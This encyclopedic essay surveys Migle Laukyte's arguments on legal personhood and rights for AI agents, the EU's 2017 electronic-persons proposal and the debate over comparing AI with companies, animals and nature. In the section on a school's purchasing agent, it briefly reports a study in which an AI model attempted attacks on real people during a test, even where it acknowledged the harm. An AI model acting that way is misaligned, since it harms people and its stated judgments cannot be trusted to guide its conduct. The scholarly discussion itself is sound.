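# Migle Laukyte on legal personhood and rights for AI agents

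## Laukyte's work, legal personhood and the European proposal for electronic persons

Migle Laukyte is a legal scholar at Universitat Pompeu Fabra in Barcelona who works on the legal status of artificial intelligence. She mainly asks whether artificial agents (software systems or robots that act with some independence from their makers and users) could hold rights, and how that would affect the rights of humans. Between 2013 and 2019 she looked for grounds on which future AI might hold rights or deserve moral consideration by comparing it with animals, organised groups such as companies, and the natural environment, but by 2021 she was arguing that neither companies nor AI should be classed as persons.

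Laukyte took her doctorate at the University of Bologna, with a dissertation on the present and future regulation of intelligent computer programs. According to *Migle Laukyte*, a staff profile from Universidad Carlos III de Madrid (UC3M), she then held a Max Weber fellowship at the European University Institute in Florence from 2012 to 2014 and stayed on to work on a European project about liability for automated technologies. From September 2015 to June 2019 she ran the ALLIES project at UC3M. It was meant to examine how lawyers had dealt with entities that previously had no legal recognition, especially companies, and whether the same solutions could work for AI. She is now an associate professor at Pompeu Fabra, where, as UPF notes, she also coordinates the doctoral programme in law. She sits on the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, an independent body that advises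 the European Commission, and 4YFN's *Migle Laukyte*, a conference biography, gives her current term as 2025 to 2028.

Her main papers on the subject are a 2013 working paper on robots and animals, "Artificial Agents among Us" (2017) on organised groups, "Against Human Exceptionalism" (2019) on environmental ethics, and "The intelligent machine" (2021) on companies and AI.

### Legal persons and their rights

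A legal person is anything the law treats as able to hold rights and duties of its own. Kurki (2023), in *Legal Personhood*, distinguishes this status from being human and from mattering morally. A newborn baby is a legal person even though other people must exercise its rights for it. The law largely denied enslaved people this status even though they were as human as their owners. Many people think that animals matter morally, yet most legal systems class them as things. A company is a legal person everywhere in the West, and people can sue it without believing that it has a mind or feelings.

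Companies also show that a legal person can have some rights without having all of them. A company can own a building, sign a lease and go to court, but it cannot marry or be anyone's child. Novelli, Floridi and Sartor point out in *AI as Legal Persons* that EU data protection law gives companies no data protection rights. Companies' rights vary between legal systems, and in the United States they include some constitutional rights, which Kurki calls an idiosyncrasy of American law.

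Lawyers disagree about how many rights and duties an entity needs before it counts as a person. On what Novelli and colleagues call the singularist view, one right or duty is enough, so an animal or a river under legal protection would already qualify. On the cluster view, a person holds (or could hold) a large set of legal roles, such as owning property, making contracts, starting lawsuits and answering for wrongdoing. Someone who proposes "personhood" for a robot might therefore mean one narrow duty or something close to the legal position of an adult human.

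"Right" is ambiguous too. Early in the twentieth century, the American jurist Wesley Newcomb Hohfeld noticed that lawyers used the word for four different legal positions. One contract can contain all four. Suppose a bakery orders fifty sacks of flour from a mill for 1,000 euros, with delivery on Friday and a clause that lets the bakery cancel until Wednesday.

- A claim is a right that someone else has a duty to satisfy. The bakery has a claim to the flour, and the mill has a duty to deliver it.
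- A privilege is freedom from a duty. Once the bakery owns the flour it may bake with it, resell it or let it go stale, and the mill has no ground for complaint.
- A power is the ability to change a legal position. If the bakery cancels on Tuesday, it ends the mill's duty to deliver and its own duty to pay.
- An immunity is protection against someone else's power. The mill cannot raise the price to 1,200 euros just by sending a letter.

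Different parties can hold these positions, and with artificial agents they probably would. If purchasing software places the order, it has done what a holder of a power does, since a contract now exists, but the claim to the flour belongs to the bakery. Novelli and colleagues describe two packages that a legislature could choose for AI. If it treated AI systems like children, they would be protected against harm but could not contract or sue on their own, so in Hohfeld's terms they would hold mostly claims. If it treated them like companies, they would have few protections and a general capacity to contract and sue, so they would hold mostly powers. An argument for one package gives very little support to the other.

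Theories of rights also differ on what it takes to hold a claim. Under the interest theory, a being has a right when someone's duty serves its interests, which fits animals well, at least those that can suffer. Under the will theory, a right-holder is whoever can enforce or waive the duty, which excludes animals. Artificial agents seem to fit the will theory better, since software can already send a demand for payment or cancel an order, but it is much harder to say what would be good or bad for the software itself.

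### What the Parliament asked for in 2017

On 16 February 2017 the European Parliament adopted the resolution *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017). The vote was 451 to 138 with 20 abstentions, according to the Parliament's summary. The Parliament was asking the Commission, which drafts EU legislation, for a legislative proposal. The resolution itself did not create any law.

The controversy arose from paragraph 59, in which the Parliament asked the Commission to "explore, analyse and consider" the implications of six possible solutions when assessing the impact of a future law. Five concern money and record-keeping: compulsory insurance for certain robots; a fund for damage that insurance does not cover; limited liability for makers, owners and users who pay into a fund or jointly take out insurance; a choice between one general fund and a separate fund for each category of robot; and a public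 register linking each robot to its fund. The sixth, paragraph 59(f), is a special legal status "in the long run", under which at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots could become "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". The Parliament added that electronic personality might apply where robots make autonomous decisions or otherwise deal independently with third parties.

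The resolution lists features for the Commission to consider in defining a "smart robot". Such a robot gains autonomy through sensors or by exchanging data with its surroundings, adapts its behaviour to those surroundings, has at least a minor physical support and is not biologically alive. The ability to learn from experience is optional. Taken literally, the list excludes an artificial agent that exists only as software, however capable.

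The proposal arose from concerns about liability. A delivery robot might learn a new route from its own experience and knock down a pedestrian, even though the owner used it properly and the programmer could not have foreseen the route. Under the EU's product liability directive of 1985, the pedestrian would have to prove the damage, a defect and the causal link between them, but the robot may have had no defect when it left the factory. The Parliament feared that in such cases it would be impossible to identify anyone who had to pay under the traditional rules. It had a similar worry about machines that choose their own business partners and negotiate terms with them.

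Mady Delvaux, the member who drafted the report, explained the idea to Weng (2016) in the interview *A European perspective on robot law*. She said that as robots made more decisions for themselves, a crucial question was whether the owner should still be liable for the damage. She called electronic personality "a possible way forward", but said that self-driving cars and drones had to come first and that personality could be an option "later, in a second step".

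The gap is narrower than the resolution suggests. The Parliament acknowledged that existing law could hold makers, owners or users strictly liable, which requires proof only of damage and of its causal link to the robot's harmful functioning, not of carelessness. Paragraph 56 also states that, at least for the time being, "the responsibility must lie with a human and not a robot".

A robot with no assets cannot pay for any damage it causes, so someone would have to fund it. The insurance and compensation schemes in the first five options already provide money for compensation, so the pedestrian gets paid whether or not the robot is a person. Paragraph 59(f) adds a single defendant to sue, which has some value when ten companies have worked on one machine. But a defendant that pays from its own funds must be able to own them, so an electronic person would need some rights, which the Parliament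 did not specify, as well as the duty to compensate.

### The open letter and the replies to it

While the Commission was preparing its first communication on AI, Nathalie Nevejans, a lecturer in law at the University of Artois, wrote an open letter urging it to leave electronic persons out. TechSPARK's *Bristol AI experts say rights for robots could be dangerous for humanity* (2018) reported 156 signatories to the letter, dated 5 April 2018. By 8 June there were 257, according to RENFORCE Blog's *Legal Status of Robots* (2018), a post by a legal scholar who had decided to sign. Euronews (2018) quoted the signatories' view that the new status would be "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic".

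They first rejected as false the premise that nobody could prove human liability for damage by a self-learning robot. At a seminar in Utrecht that May, Roeland de Bruijn and Madeleine de Cock Buning made the related point that, for now, one can still trace the human involvement. Delvaux had said two years before the letter that she was thinking of later robots, so the two sides were partly arguing about different periods.

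The signatories also thought that the Parliament had overestimated what robots could do, and they blamed science fiction and sensational press reports. The Irish Times' *Robotics experts tell EU to stop relying on science fiction* quoted their charge of "a superficial understanding" of how robots learn and how unpredictable they are. This judgement was about the technology of 2018 and becomes less convincing as systems improve. Their point about liability holds up better, because a legislature can make an owner liable for a machine however capable it is.

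Next they went through the legal models that an electronic person might copy, and rejected each. A status modelled on the human being, they argued, would give robots human rights, which would conflict with the rights of humans and with the European Convention on Human Rights. Defenders answered that nobody had proposed this. The aim, as Raconteur put it, was less to give robots human rights than to keep AI a machine with human backing that is accountable in law. Delcker's *Europe divided over robot ‘personhood’* likewise described a status that could let robots carry their own insurance and be liable for damage. The defenders seem right on this point, because the objection works only if legal personhood must include all the rights of a human being, and companies are legal persons without having all of those rights.

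The signatories objected to using the company as a model because a company always has natural persons behind it "to represent it and direct it", in UP' Magazine's translation, and a robot does not. This objection is harder to answer. If defenders reply that people would represent and direct the robot too, they have to explain why those people should not simply be liable themselves, and if they say that no one would, they have described what worried the signatories. But the objection assumes that people direct companies, which may not remain true. In a note to *The intelligent machine*, Laukyte observes that courts which look behind a company's legal form for the minds in charge may soon find algorithms there.

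The remaining model was the trust, in which one person manages property for the benefit of another. The signatories thought this was too complicated, and it would still need a human trustee.

Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield who signed the letter, had a more practical fear that companies would "slime out of their responsibilities" to consumers and victims. The Parliament had guarded against some of this by opposing any cap on compensation merely because a non-human agent had caused the harm, except in cases of property damage. But it had also asked the Commission to consider limited liability for manufacturers that contribute to a fund, so Sharkey's fear had some basis.

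Another difficulty, raised in Utrecht, was how a court would tell which robots qualify. The Parliament had defined autonomy as the ability to take decisions and carry them out "independently of external control or influence". RENFORCE Blog pointed out that, on a loose reading, even the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few fixed rules, counts as taking decisions. A strict reading would exclude every robot, since nothing humans have built is free of external influence. Defenders of electronic personhood would have needed a test between these two readings.

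### Laukyte on the resolution and the letter

Laukyte touches on this dispute at the end of *Against Human Exceptionalism*, where she notes a debate on whether to recognise electronic personhood for robots and whether current law can manage the problems their use creates. Before either question gets a definite answer, she writes, "we need to challenge our assumptions". She means human-centred assumptions, above all the habit of seeing AI systems as mere things and asking only what use they are to us. The chapter draws on Deep Ecology, the environmental philosophy that finds value in nature whatever its use to humans. Because its subject is moral consideration, the chapter does not settle the proposal in paragraph 59(f), and a reader could accept everything in it and still prefer compulsory insurance to electronic persons.

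In *The intelligent machine* she credits the resolution with sparking academic and political debate about robots, and discusses the letter as one of the responses to it. She concludes that lawyers should stop using the fiction of the person for things that are not persons, and should think of both companies and AI as intelligent machines. In practice this puts her close to the letter's signatories, who also opposed electronic persons. But their case began from what robots can do and who can be liable for them, while hers begins from companies, which she thinks have used their personhood to claim rights that belong to humans. She is also more tentative. She considers robots "more means than ends in themselves", but adds that their future evolution may change her mind, and calls the argument a work in progress.

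### What the EU did instead

The Commission's communication of April 2018 contained no proposal for electronic persons, and the Parliament itself dropped the idea in October 2020. In its resolution on civil liability for AI, the Parliament found legal personality for AI systems unnecessary, because harm from them nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with the system. Where nobody can trace the harm to a particular human decision, the Parliament proposed holding liable the people who create, maintain or control the risk. It proposed strict liability and compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk systems. Nevejans and her co-signatories had taken much the same position in 2018.

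In *Refusing to award legal personality to AI*, Papakonstantinou and de Hert (2020) argued that the Parliament was wrong to retreat from legal personality for AI. They described the choice as one between making new law and patching existing legal tools.

The EU chose piecemeal legal changes. One of these, an AI liability directive that the Commission proposed in 2022, would have helped victims who had to prove that someone was at fault. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume a causal link between the fault and the AI system's output. The member states and the Parliament never agreed on it, and the Commission withdrew it in 2025.

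The revised product liability directive passed in 2024 and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Software, including AI, now counts as a product, and its developer counts as a manufacturer. When deciding whether a product is defective, courts must consider the effect of its ability to keep learning after release. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant who shows that a defect or a causal link is likely can ask the court to presume it. The pedestrian injured by the delivery robot would therefore have a much better chance of bringing a workable claim against the manufacturer. The directive still requires a defect, so if a robot was as safe as people were entitled to expect and still caused harm, the victim would have to rely on national law.

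The AI Act, also from 2024, imposes duties that apply before any harm occurs. All of them fall on people or organisations, namely providers, who develop AI systems or have them developed and place them on the market under their own name, and deployers, who use them professionally. For high-risk systems, providers must manage risks, keep technical documentation and design for human oversight, while deployers must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and monitor how it runs.

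Pizzetti (2025), in *Robots and the Transformations of Legal Personhood*, writes that EU law treats even the most advanced AI as a product, and so as a thing rather than a person. He doubts that this old division between persons and things will hold for highly autonomous systems, and proposes an intermediate category, "legal agentivity". This category would recognise that such systems can act in legal transactions without giving them the dignity or rights of a human being.

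## The comparison with companies and other organised groups

Laukyte's fullest case for AI rights starts from the rights that companies already have. Laukyte sketched it in *Artificial agents* (2014), a short chapter on what follows from thinking about artificial agents in terms of their capacities, and developed it at length in *Artificial agents among us* (2017). Both draw on the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, whose book *Group Agency* (2011) is about group agents, meaning organised groups, such as companies, that others can judge and hold responsible as single actors.

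The 2017 argument comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. Group agents hold rights because they meet four conditions: they are rational, they interact with other agents, they can bear responsibility, and they are persons in the sense that they can take part in a system of mutual obligations.
2. Group agents are not human, so being nonhuman does not rule an agent out as a holder of rights.
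3. Artificial agents could meet the same four conditions.
4. It would be inconsistent to recognise rights for group agents and deny them to artificial agents that meet the same conditions.
5. So artificial agents that meet the conditions should have rights similar to those of group agents.

Laukyte's conclusion applies only to machines that meet its conditions. She asks why companies have rights and whether the same reasons apply to AI. She denies that AI should have rights merely because companies have them.

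Laukyte's own account of legal history makes the opening premise doubtful as a description of the law. She traces companies' ability to sue and be sued to an American case, *Trustees of Dartmouth College v. Woodward* (1819). The reasons she gives for the ruling are practical: the growing role of companies in society and an interest in promoting economic growth and risk-taking. Today, too, no one checks for rationality or moral judgment when a founder registers a company that has no staff.

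The premise is more plausible as a claim that only something that can act and answer for its actions is eligible for such rights, because nothing else could make proper use of them. Meeting the four conditions would then make an agent a candidate for rights, but granting it any would require a further reason. Laukyte seems to accept this, since she writes that the reasons for ascribing rights must extend beyond an agent's capacities.

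### Rationality and interaction

For List and Pettit, an agent represents how things are, has a goal for how they should be, and can act to bring about that goal. Laukyte gives the example of a thermostat set to 25°C in a room at 15°C. If the thermostat warms the room, it counts as a rational agent. If it sets the temperature at 10°C, although it is not broken and its designers meant it to reach the set temperature, nobody can make rational sense of what it does, and it is not a rational agent.

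Laukyte relies on what Daniel Dennett calls the intentional stance, which means explaining a thing's behaviour as if it were a rational agent with beliefs and desires, without looking at its inner workings. She can take this stance towards the thermostat without believing that it wants anything. On this approach, a company and a robot can both be rational without a conscious mind. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, is stricter. He treats the success of such explanations as good evidence of agency, but holds that agency itself consists in actually having representations, goals and the ability to act on them.

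Laukyte adds interaction to the argument, since nobody would give rights to a thermostat. When agents affect one another, some gain or suffer harm, so it makes sense to ask who is entitled to the gain and who is responsible for the harm. Agents also take on roles, such as buyer and seller, and need certain rights to fill them.

Laukyte requires agents to be interactive in order to exclude devices such as thermostats, but she also holds that an agent is interactive simply by acting in any environment, because other agents live there too. By that standard a thermostat interacts with everyone in the room, so the condition doesn't exclude it. Elsewhere in the article she describes interaction more demandingly, as a capacity to deal intelligently with others. That would exclude the thermostat, but it is close to what she later requires for personhood. On either reading, she has to rely mostly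 on responsibility and personhood to exclude such devices.

### Responsibility and personhood

Laukyte takes three requirements for responsibility from List and Pettit. The agent must face a morally significant choice, be able to judge its options as right or wrong, and control which one it takes.

Her example is a military robot that encounters a child soldier preparing to shoot at civilians. The robot might fire, disable the child in some other way or do nothing. This choice is morally significant even if moral considerations play no part in how the robot makes it. To meet the requirement of judgment, the robot would also have to understand what is at stake and decide whether using deadly force on a child or leaving the civilians as targets is the lesser evil.

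A critic could object that a robot lacks control because its designers decide what it does. Laukyte borrows List and Pettit's reply to a similar worry about groups. Designers need not take all control away from a robot, just as neurons do not take control away from a person or members from a group. The case for control may be stronger for robots than for groups. As List points out, a group can act only if some of its members do, whereas an AI system may run with little or no human input once it is in operation. He compares designers to parents, who help shape their children but are not normally responsible for what those children do as adults.

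Laukyte also finds the three requirements in the law of negligence, where a claimant must show a duty, a breach of it, a causal link and damage. She thinks a breach presupposes a defendant who can understand what is at stake. This seems too strong. A referee quoted by List observed that the test for negligence is objective, because courts judge the defendant's conduct against a standard regardless of the defendant's own moral understanding. If an AI system acts unreasonably while serving its owner's purposes, a court could make the owner pay without deciding whether the system can tell right from wrong.

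Laukyte adopts List and Pettit's performative view of personhood, on which a person is whatever can be a "knowledgeable and competent party" to a system of obligations. Such an agent can take on duties towards others, rely on their duties towards it, and know what each side may expect. She does not use resemblance to human beings as the test, since a mannequin resembles one, and she finds the search for an inner essence too speculative to be of practical use.

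To extend the performative view to machines, she compares it to the Turing test, in which a machine shows intelligence by how well it keeps up a conversation. Other writers have proposed similar tests for intelligence, consciousness and personhood in things other than groups, and she doubts that a conscious, intelligent being could lack personhood. The comparison probably weakens her case, because passing a test for one of these qualities is poor evidence of another. Companies are persons on the performative view without being conscious, and a chimpanzee is presumably conscious but cannot take on a contractual duty. She also doesn't need the comparison, since the performative definition doesn't mention humans or groups and applies directly to any agent that can do what it describes.

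A more serious difficulty is that being a party to obligations depends partly on the law. A company can owe a debt because the law lets it own money. Even if software negotiates a sale flawlessly, its user owes the debt, just as the user holds the claim to the bakery's flour. An artificial agent can therefore show that it understands and follows the rules, but it cannot become a full party to obligations until someone grants it the disputed status.

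### What groups have that machines lack

Laukyte discusses two differences between groups and machines that might defeat the comparison. The more obvious one is that a group consists of individual agents, while an artificial agent generally does not. She replies that a group agent is a single entity whose agency is not the sum of its members' agency.

Three directors, for example, will open a factory only if it is both safe and affordable. Ana thinks it is both, Ben thinks it is safe but too expensive, and Carla thinks it is affordable but unsafe. If they vote on the plan as a whole, they reject it by two to one. If they vote on each question separately, safety and affordability each pass by two to one, and the company is committed to a factory that most of its directors oppose. The company's decision therefore depends on its voting procedure as well as its directors' opinions.

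The other difference is the kind of autonomy each has. A group's attitudes depend on its members' attitudes, but in ways that can be too complex for anyone to work out the group's position by studying the members individually. An artificial agent gets its autonomy from its designers and then, Laukyte argues, strengthens it by learning from experience. A critic may think that this designed autonomy falls below the minimum that a member of society needs. Laukyte answers that the limit comes from current technology, which can improve. She also thinks that a minimum degree of autonomy is uninformative unless one considers how each agent exercises its autonomy.

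The first half of that answer has held up well, since AI agents now carry out long tasks without supervision. Her claim about learning fits them less well, because although many agents keep notes and adapt within a task, the underlying model usually stays the same until its developer retrains it.

Laukyte's structural reply works for agency in general, but it does not help with moral judgment. A company can recognise a wrong because people in it can. She concedes that List and Pettit's account of how groups do this cannot apply to machines, which have no members to do the judging. She also concedes that moral judgment is the hardest requirement for an artificial agent to meet. She answers that nothing in a machine's programming rules out such an ability in future, and that a machine might begin to develop it by learning from humans who behave well. In the meantime, observers can take the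 intentional stance and interpret the machine's behaviour as consistent with moral reasoning.

The first answer is reasonable, but it establishes only a possibility. Under the second, far too many machines could count as having moral judgment. If the military robot holds its fire because a child's outline does not match its stored images of enemy soldiers, its behaviour is consistent with mercy, but it might still shoot a tall fifteen-year-old. Dennett's own criterion is more demanding than Laukyte's use of it, because he requires the stance to be useful for predicting a great deal of behaviour. By that criterion, a machine would count as having moral judgment only if assuming that it weighs harm and fairness made its conduct easier to predict across many unfamiliar situations.

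List responds to the same problem by asking for what Pettit calls conversability. Other people can challenge a conversable agent with moral reasons, and it can change course or justify itself in reply. Well-run companies achieve this through compliance departments and ethics committees. List allows that this ability may come entirely from their members, but thinks its origin does not matter as long as the company as a whole responds to reasons. An AI system would need another mechanism. He did not claim in 2021 that any existing system had one, and he described moral agency as difficult to implement.

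### Why anyone would hold a machine responsible

List's interest in the question comes from cases where individuals seem to bear too little responsibility for the harm. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the ferry company, but nobody bore a degree of legal responsibility that seemed to fit the disaster. In *Group Responsibility*, List (2019) argued that holding organisations themselves responsible can close some of these gaps. His 2021 paper extends the idea to AI and credits Laukyte with the most extensive earlier discussion of the parallel between organisations and AI. He also suggests that group agents are a special case of artificial intelligence, one that runs on people instead of electronics.

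He does not infer responsibility from the need for it. A hurricane may do enormous damage for which no human is to blame, but that does not make the hurricane responsible. So he keeps conditions much like Laukyte's and proposes that regulators allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system can bear responsibility or its legal representatives take it on.

*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a published comment on the paper, objects that requiring moral AI is too onerous, given the technical challenges and the other ways of checking a system's quality. List's alternative, transferring liability, avoids the technical problem. But like the EU Parliament's 2020 proposal to make operators liable, it leaves little practical reason to treat the machine as a responsible agent.

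### A thermostat, a company and a purchasing agent

Neither Laukyte nor List compares the following three cases, and the verdicts are not theirs.

A thermostat that heats a room to the set temperature is rational in List and Pettit's thin sense, and it interacts under Laukyte's broad definition. On a hospital ward, its output may even matter morally. But it lacks judgment, because a simple rule about temperature predicts everything it does, and supposing that it knows cold is bad for patients does not improve the prediction. It is also not a person, because it cannot take on an obligation.

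An ordinary company passes this test because it pursues goals in light of what it knows, deals with customers and suppliers, employs people who can recognise a wrong and stop it, and makes and keeps contracts. This becomes less certain as a company hands decisions to software, because the people who supply its moral judgment may no longer see the choices. Philosophers are still working on such mixed groups. The programme of the University of Oxford's 2025 conference *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency* opened with a talk by David Storrs-Fox on whether a group of humans and AI can be blameworthy.

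A private school might use an AI agent of 2026 to buy fifty chairs for under 2,000 euros. The agent compares shops, asks about delivery dates, places the order and pays from the school's account. It is rational, and it interacts even in the demanding sense. One shop might offer a discount to registered charities. The school is not one, but the agent can get the discount by ticking a box. The agent then has a morally significant choice and, within the permissions the school has given it, control over what it does.

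If someone asks the agent whether ticking the box would be wrong, it will very likely say yes and explain why, which the child-soldier robot of 2017 could not do. But List's version of the judgment requirement includes responding appropriately to one's own judgments, and an agent that answers well may still act badly. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) investigated an attack that an AI model had attempted on real people during a test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) later reported in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that the model frequently attacked even in cases where it said, when asked directly, that this would harm real people.

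This does not show that the purchasing agent fails the requirement. People also do things they know to be wrong, and others blame them more for it. An agent would fail if its moral judgments had no influence on its conduct, and occasional lapses do not prove that. The school could find out more by checking how often the agent leaves the box blank when nobody has raised the question, and whether an objection from the shop changes what it does next time.

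The result for personhood is mixed. The agent can track what the school and the shop owe each other, complain about a late delivery and arrange a return. But the school owes the price, and the agent has no money of its own.

### Enabling rights and who must benefit from them

If the purchasing agent met all four conditions, Laukyte would give it enabling rights rather than a full set of human rights. People design enabling rights so that an agent can exercise its particular capacities. She compares them to John Rawls's primary goods, the things every rational person presumably wants, such as liberties, opportunities and income. Unlike Rawls's list, which is the same for everybody, enabling rights vary with the agent. She uses "right" broadly enough to cover all of Hohfeld's positions, and attaches duties, so that an agent with the right to make a contract must also perform it. The purchasing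 agent would need a power to conclude sales and, like the Parliament's electronic person, a way to own money.

A capacity alone cannot justify a right, however. An agent that is good at finding bargains may be just as good at lying to get them, so someone has to decide which abilities deserve support. Laukyte also sees a risk in choosing a very broad capacity, such as rationality, because humans and machines that share it would then have equal status.

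List and Pettit argue that a group should have rights only so far as this benefits human beings. Laukyte calls this rule anthropocentric. Her alternative, the inter-relational viewpoint, is to ask what kind of social environment people would create by granting the rights, and whether they would like to live in it. She argues that humans and groups depend on each other, since nobody can live entirely outside a group or community, and that what allows the shared environment to thrive allows humans to thrive too.

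She calls the human-benefit rule perfectly reasonable for group agents because humans create them and they could not exist without humans. But humans also create artificial agents, so there is some tension in her defence. The argument from mutual dependence is also weaker for AI than for groups, because people have always depended on families and communities in a way that they do not depend on purchasing software. It could become stronger if hospitals, markets and public offices came to rely on artificial agents that were hard to replace.

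List later restated the rule so that it no longer covers only human interests. Companies and AI systems may have what he calls derivative rights if granting those rights promotes the interests of beings that matter in themselves, meaning humans and perhaps other living creatures. In 2021 he suspected that granting AI such rights did not meet this condition while its autonomy remained limited, but that this might change. He thought that holding rights for its own sake would require an entity to have at least the potential for subjective experience, which he believed groups and the AI systems of the time lacked. Laukyte's four conditions do not include subjective experience.

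List's rule and Laukyte's viewpoint seem to lead to the same result for the purchasing agent. Under List's rule, rights for the agent would have to help someone, and it is hard to see whom, since the school can already buy its chairs and the shop already has a customer it can sue. From Laukyte's viewpoint, we would imagine a market full of software buyers that owe their own debts. Owners would be tempted to leave those buyers with very little money, and shops would learn to distrust them. That is a good reason to refuse the agent rights, but List can give it too, because his rule counts the shops' interests.

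The two approaches would differ only if a social environment could improve without benefiting anyone in it who matters. Laukyte does not defend that claim in 2017. She writes of improving "our lot" through the environment, so human welfare is still the aim, though she ends by suggesting that Deep Ecology and Martha Nussbaum's idea of world citizenship could take the argument further.

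## The comparison with animals and the natural environment

Legislators made companies legal persons largely for practical reasons, but people who want rights for animals usually base their arguments on the animals' needs. Laukyte applied that kind of argument to machines in *The capabilities approach as a bridge between animals and robots* (2013). In her 2019 chapter "Against Human Exceptionalism", she also compared AI with rivers, lakes and mountains, which have no needs in the ordinary sense.

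### From animals to robots

The capabilities approach is a theory of justice that the American philosopher Martha Nussbaum first worked out for humans. She judges a society by what its members are actually able to do and be, which depends on more than personal ability. For example, a woman who is a skilled political speaker lacks the capability that matters for justice if the law forbids her to speak in public. Nussbaum (2017), in *Working with and for Animals*, lists ten capabilities that a just nation must secure up to a minimum level: life, bodily health, bodily integrity, the use of the senses and thought, emotions, practical reason, affiliation, relations with other species, play, and control over one's environment.

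Nussbaum thinks that animals have dignity too, in as many forms as there are forms of life, and that each species needs its own version of the list. A pig needs company and room to move, for example, but not a free press. She rejects the lawyer Steven Wise's strategy of seeking rights for chimpanzees on the grounds that they resemble humans, because it leaves out most animals. She also rejects the utilitarian focus on pleasure and pain, because an animal can be deprived of something without suffering. An animal born in a cage cannot long for a habitat it has never known, so it may feel no pain at the loss.

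Laukyte's argument runs as follows:

1. What matters is what an agent can do so as to live a dignified life, more than its inherent worth.
2. This is a reason to protect the capabilities of animals as well as those of humans.
3. Future robots may be intelligent and autonomous, with capabilities of their own.
4. So there is no reason why those capabilities should not have protection too, and robots may one day be subjects of rights.

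Her later idea of enabling rights, which vary with an agent's capacities, has a similar structure. But an ability alone doesn't justify a right. A dishwasher can wash dishes, yet leaving it switched off doesn't wrong it. Nussbaum derives her list of capabilities from the idea of a life worthy of a being's dignity, and an ability counts only as part of such a life. Laukyte's argument therefore works only if some lives would be better than others for a robot.

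We can learn a good deal about what a good life is for an animal by studying how its species lives. Nussbaum can say that a contented caged bird is missing something, because birds of its kind fly. A robot has no species with a natural way of life to study, and its makers choose its aims as well as its abilities. If they built a care robot that wanted only to carry trays, we would have no comparable way to tell whether carrying trays all day was a good life for it or a deprivation they had designed it not to notice.

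### Whether the robot has to feel anything

Nussbaum does not extend her theory to robots. Since *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), she has extended it only to sentient animals, and she defends that limit at length in *Justice for Animals* (2022). As Engster (2025) explains in *Nussbaum’s Book of Wonders*, Nussbaum defines sentience broadly, to include a subjective point of view and awareness of objects as well as pleasure and pain. She includes all mammals, birds and bony fish, octopuses and their relatives, and probably reptiles and crustaceans. She excludes sharks, plants, most insects and automata. Stopping a wind-up toy from racing off a table does it no harm, because it was not striving for anything.

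Amanda Sharkey, who writes on whether robots could feel pain, quotes Nussbaum's statement that "we do no harm to non-sentient creatures when we kill them". On that view, Laukyte's conclusion holds only for sentient robots, and her argument gives no reason to think that any robots will be sentient.

Engster would drop the requirement. He asks why a spider or a sunflower must have a point of view before its striving counts, and proposes extending respect to any living thing that strives purposefully. Machines seem closer to meeting this standard, since the school's purchasing agent tries another shop when the first has no chairs, which a wind-up toy could not do. But Engster limits his proposal to living things. One reason for the limit is that an acorn grows towards being an oak, which is its own flourishing, whereas the agent works towards getting chairs for the school. If it finds none,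 it has failed at its task, but it is hard to say that it is any worse off.

Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio reject the comparison with animals altogether in *Why robots should not be treated like animals* (2018). They accept that robots and animals can both help people, and that people become attached to both, but they think these similarities matter little compared with the fact that animals suffer and robots do not. They add that future robots will not suffer either, except metaphorically.

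John Danaher (2019), in *Are robots like animals?*, replies that they assert this without much argument. He is a philosopher of technology who defends "ethical behaviourism". He argues that nobody can observe another being's feelings directly, so our best evidence that a dog or another human is sentient is how it behaves. If a robot consistently behaved as a sentient animal does, and nothing else in its behaviour counted against this, he concludes that we should treat it as having moral status. He does not say that the robots of 2019 passed this test.

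Danaher seems right that nobody can rule out robot sentience in advance, but his test is too easy for a manufacturer to manipulate. Johnson and Verdicchio discuss whether cruelty to robots might make people crueller to each other, and say that if it did, makers could design robots that show no signs of suffering. But a maker who can remove a robot's whimper with a software update can also add one, so the whimper is poor evidence of pain. Chatbots raise a similar problem because they learn from human writing, which is full of descriptions of pain. A dog's limp is better evidence because the dog did not learn to limp from descriptions of injured dogs.

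The two sides also disagree about liability. If a horse bolts through a market, its owner usually has to pay for the damage, and some writers want the same rule for robots. Johnson and Verdicchio agree that people should pay for what robots do, but their reason is that robots are manufactured products with some unpredictability. They argue that humans create a robot entirely, while an animal trainer starts with a natural being. Danaher answers that people have bred domestic animals for many generations, and that the teams who build robots don't fully understand them.

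Danaher also recalls the neuroscientist José Delgado, who stopped a charging bull by radio through electrodes in its brain. We could require every owner of a dangerous animal to install such a device, but Danaher thinks the main reason we don't is that it would be cruel. If so, how much control the law can require over a robot depends partly on whether the robot has moral status, and a legislature that insists on an off switch has already taken a position on that status.

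Danaher defends the comparison with animals by still relying on sentience and arguing about the evidence for it, whereas in 2019 Laukyte tried to do without sentience.

### Deep Ecology applied to AI

Deep Ecology, which the Norwegian philosopher Arne Naess founded in the 1970s, rests on eight principles:

1. Human and nonhuman life have value in themselves, whatever their use to humans.
2. So do the richness and diversity of life forms.
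3. Humans may reduce this diversity only to satisfy vital needs.
4. Human cultures could flourish with a much smaller population.
5. Humans interfere too much with the nonhuman world.
6. Economic, technological and political structures must therefore change.
7. People should value the quality of life above an ever higher standard of living.
8. Those who accept all this have a duty to help bring the changes about.

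Laukyte chose Deep Ecology because it does not start from human interests, takes a long view and aims at political change as well as theory. She thinks nature and AI present the same problem, which is exploitation by humans.

In applying the opening principle, Laukyte relies on Deep Ecologists' broad use of the word "life", which covers rivers and landscapes even though they are not biologically alive. She argues that if a river can count as a form of nonhuman life, so can an artificially intelligent entity. But including some nonliving things doesn't mean that all of them qualify. Gellers and Hoły-Łuczaj, in *Consider the Xenobot*, are sympathetic to her project but call Deep Ecology "a rather difficult ally" for it. In their view, Deep Ecologists value inanimate things such as rivers for being natural, meaning that they came into existence independently of human beings, which robots did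 not.

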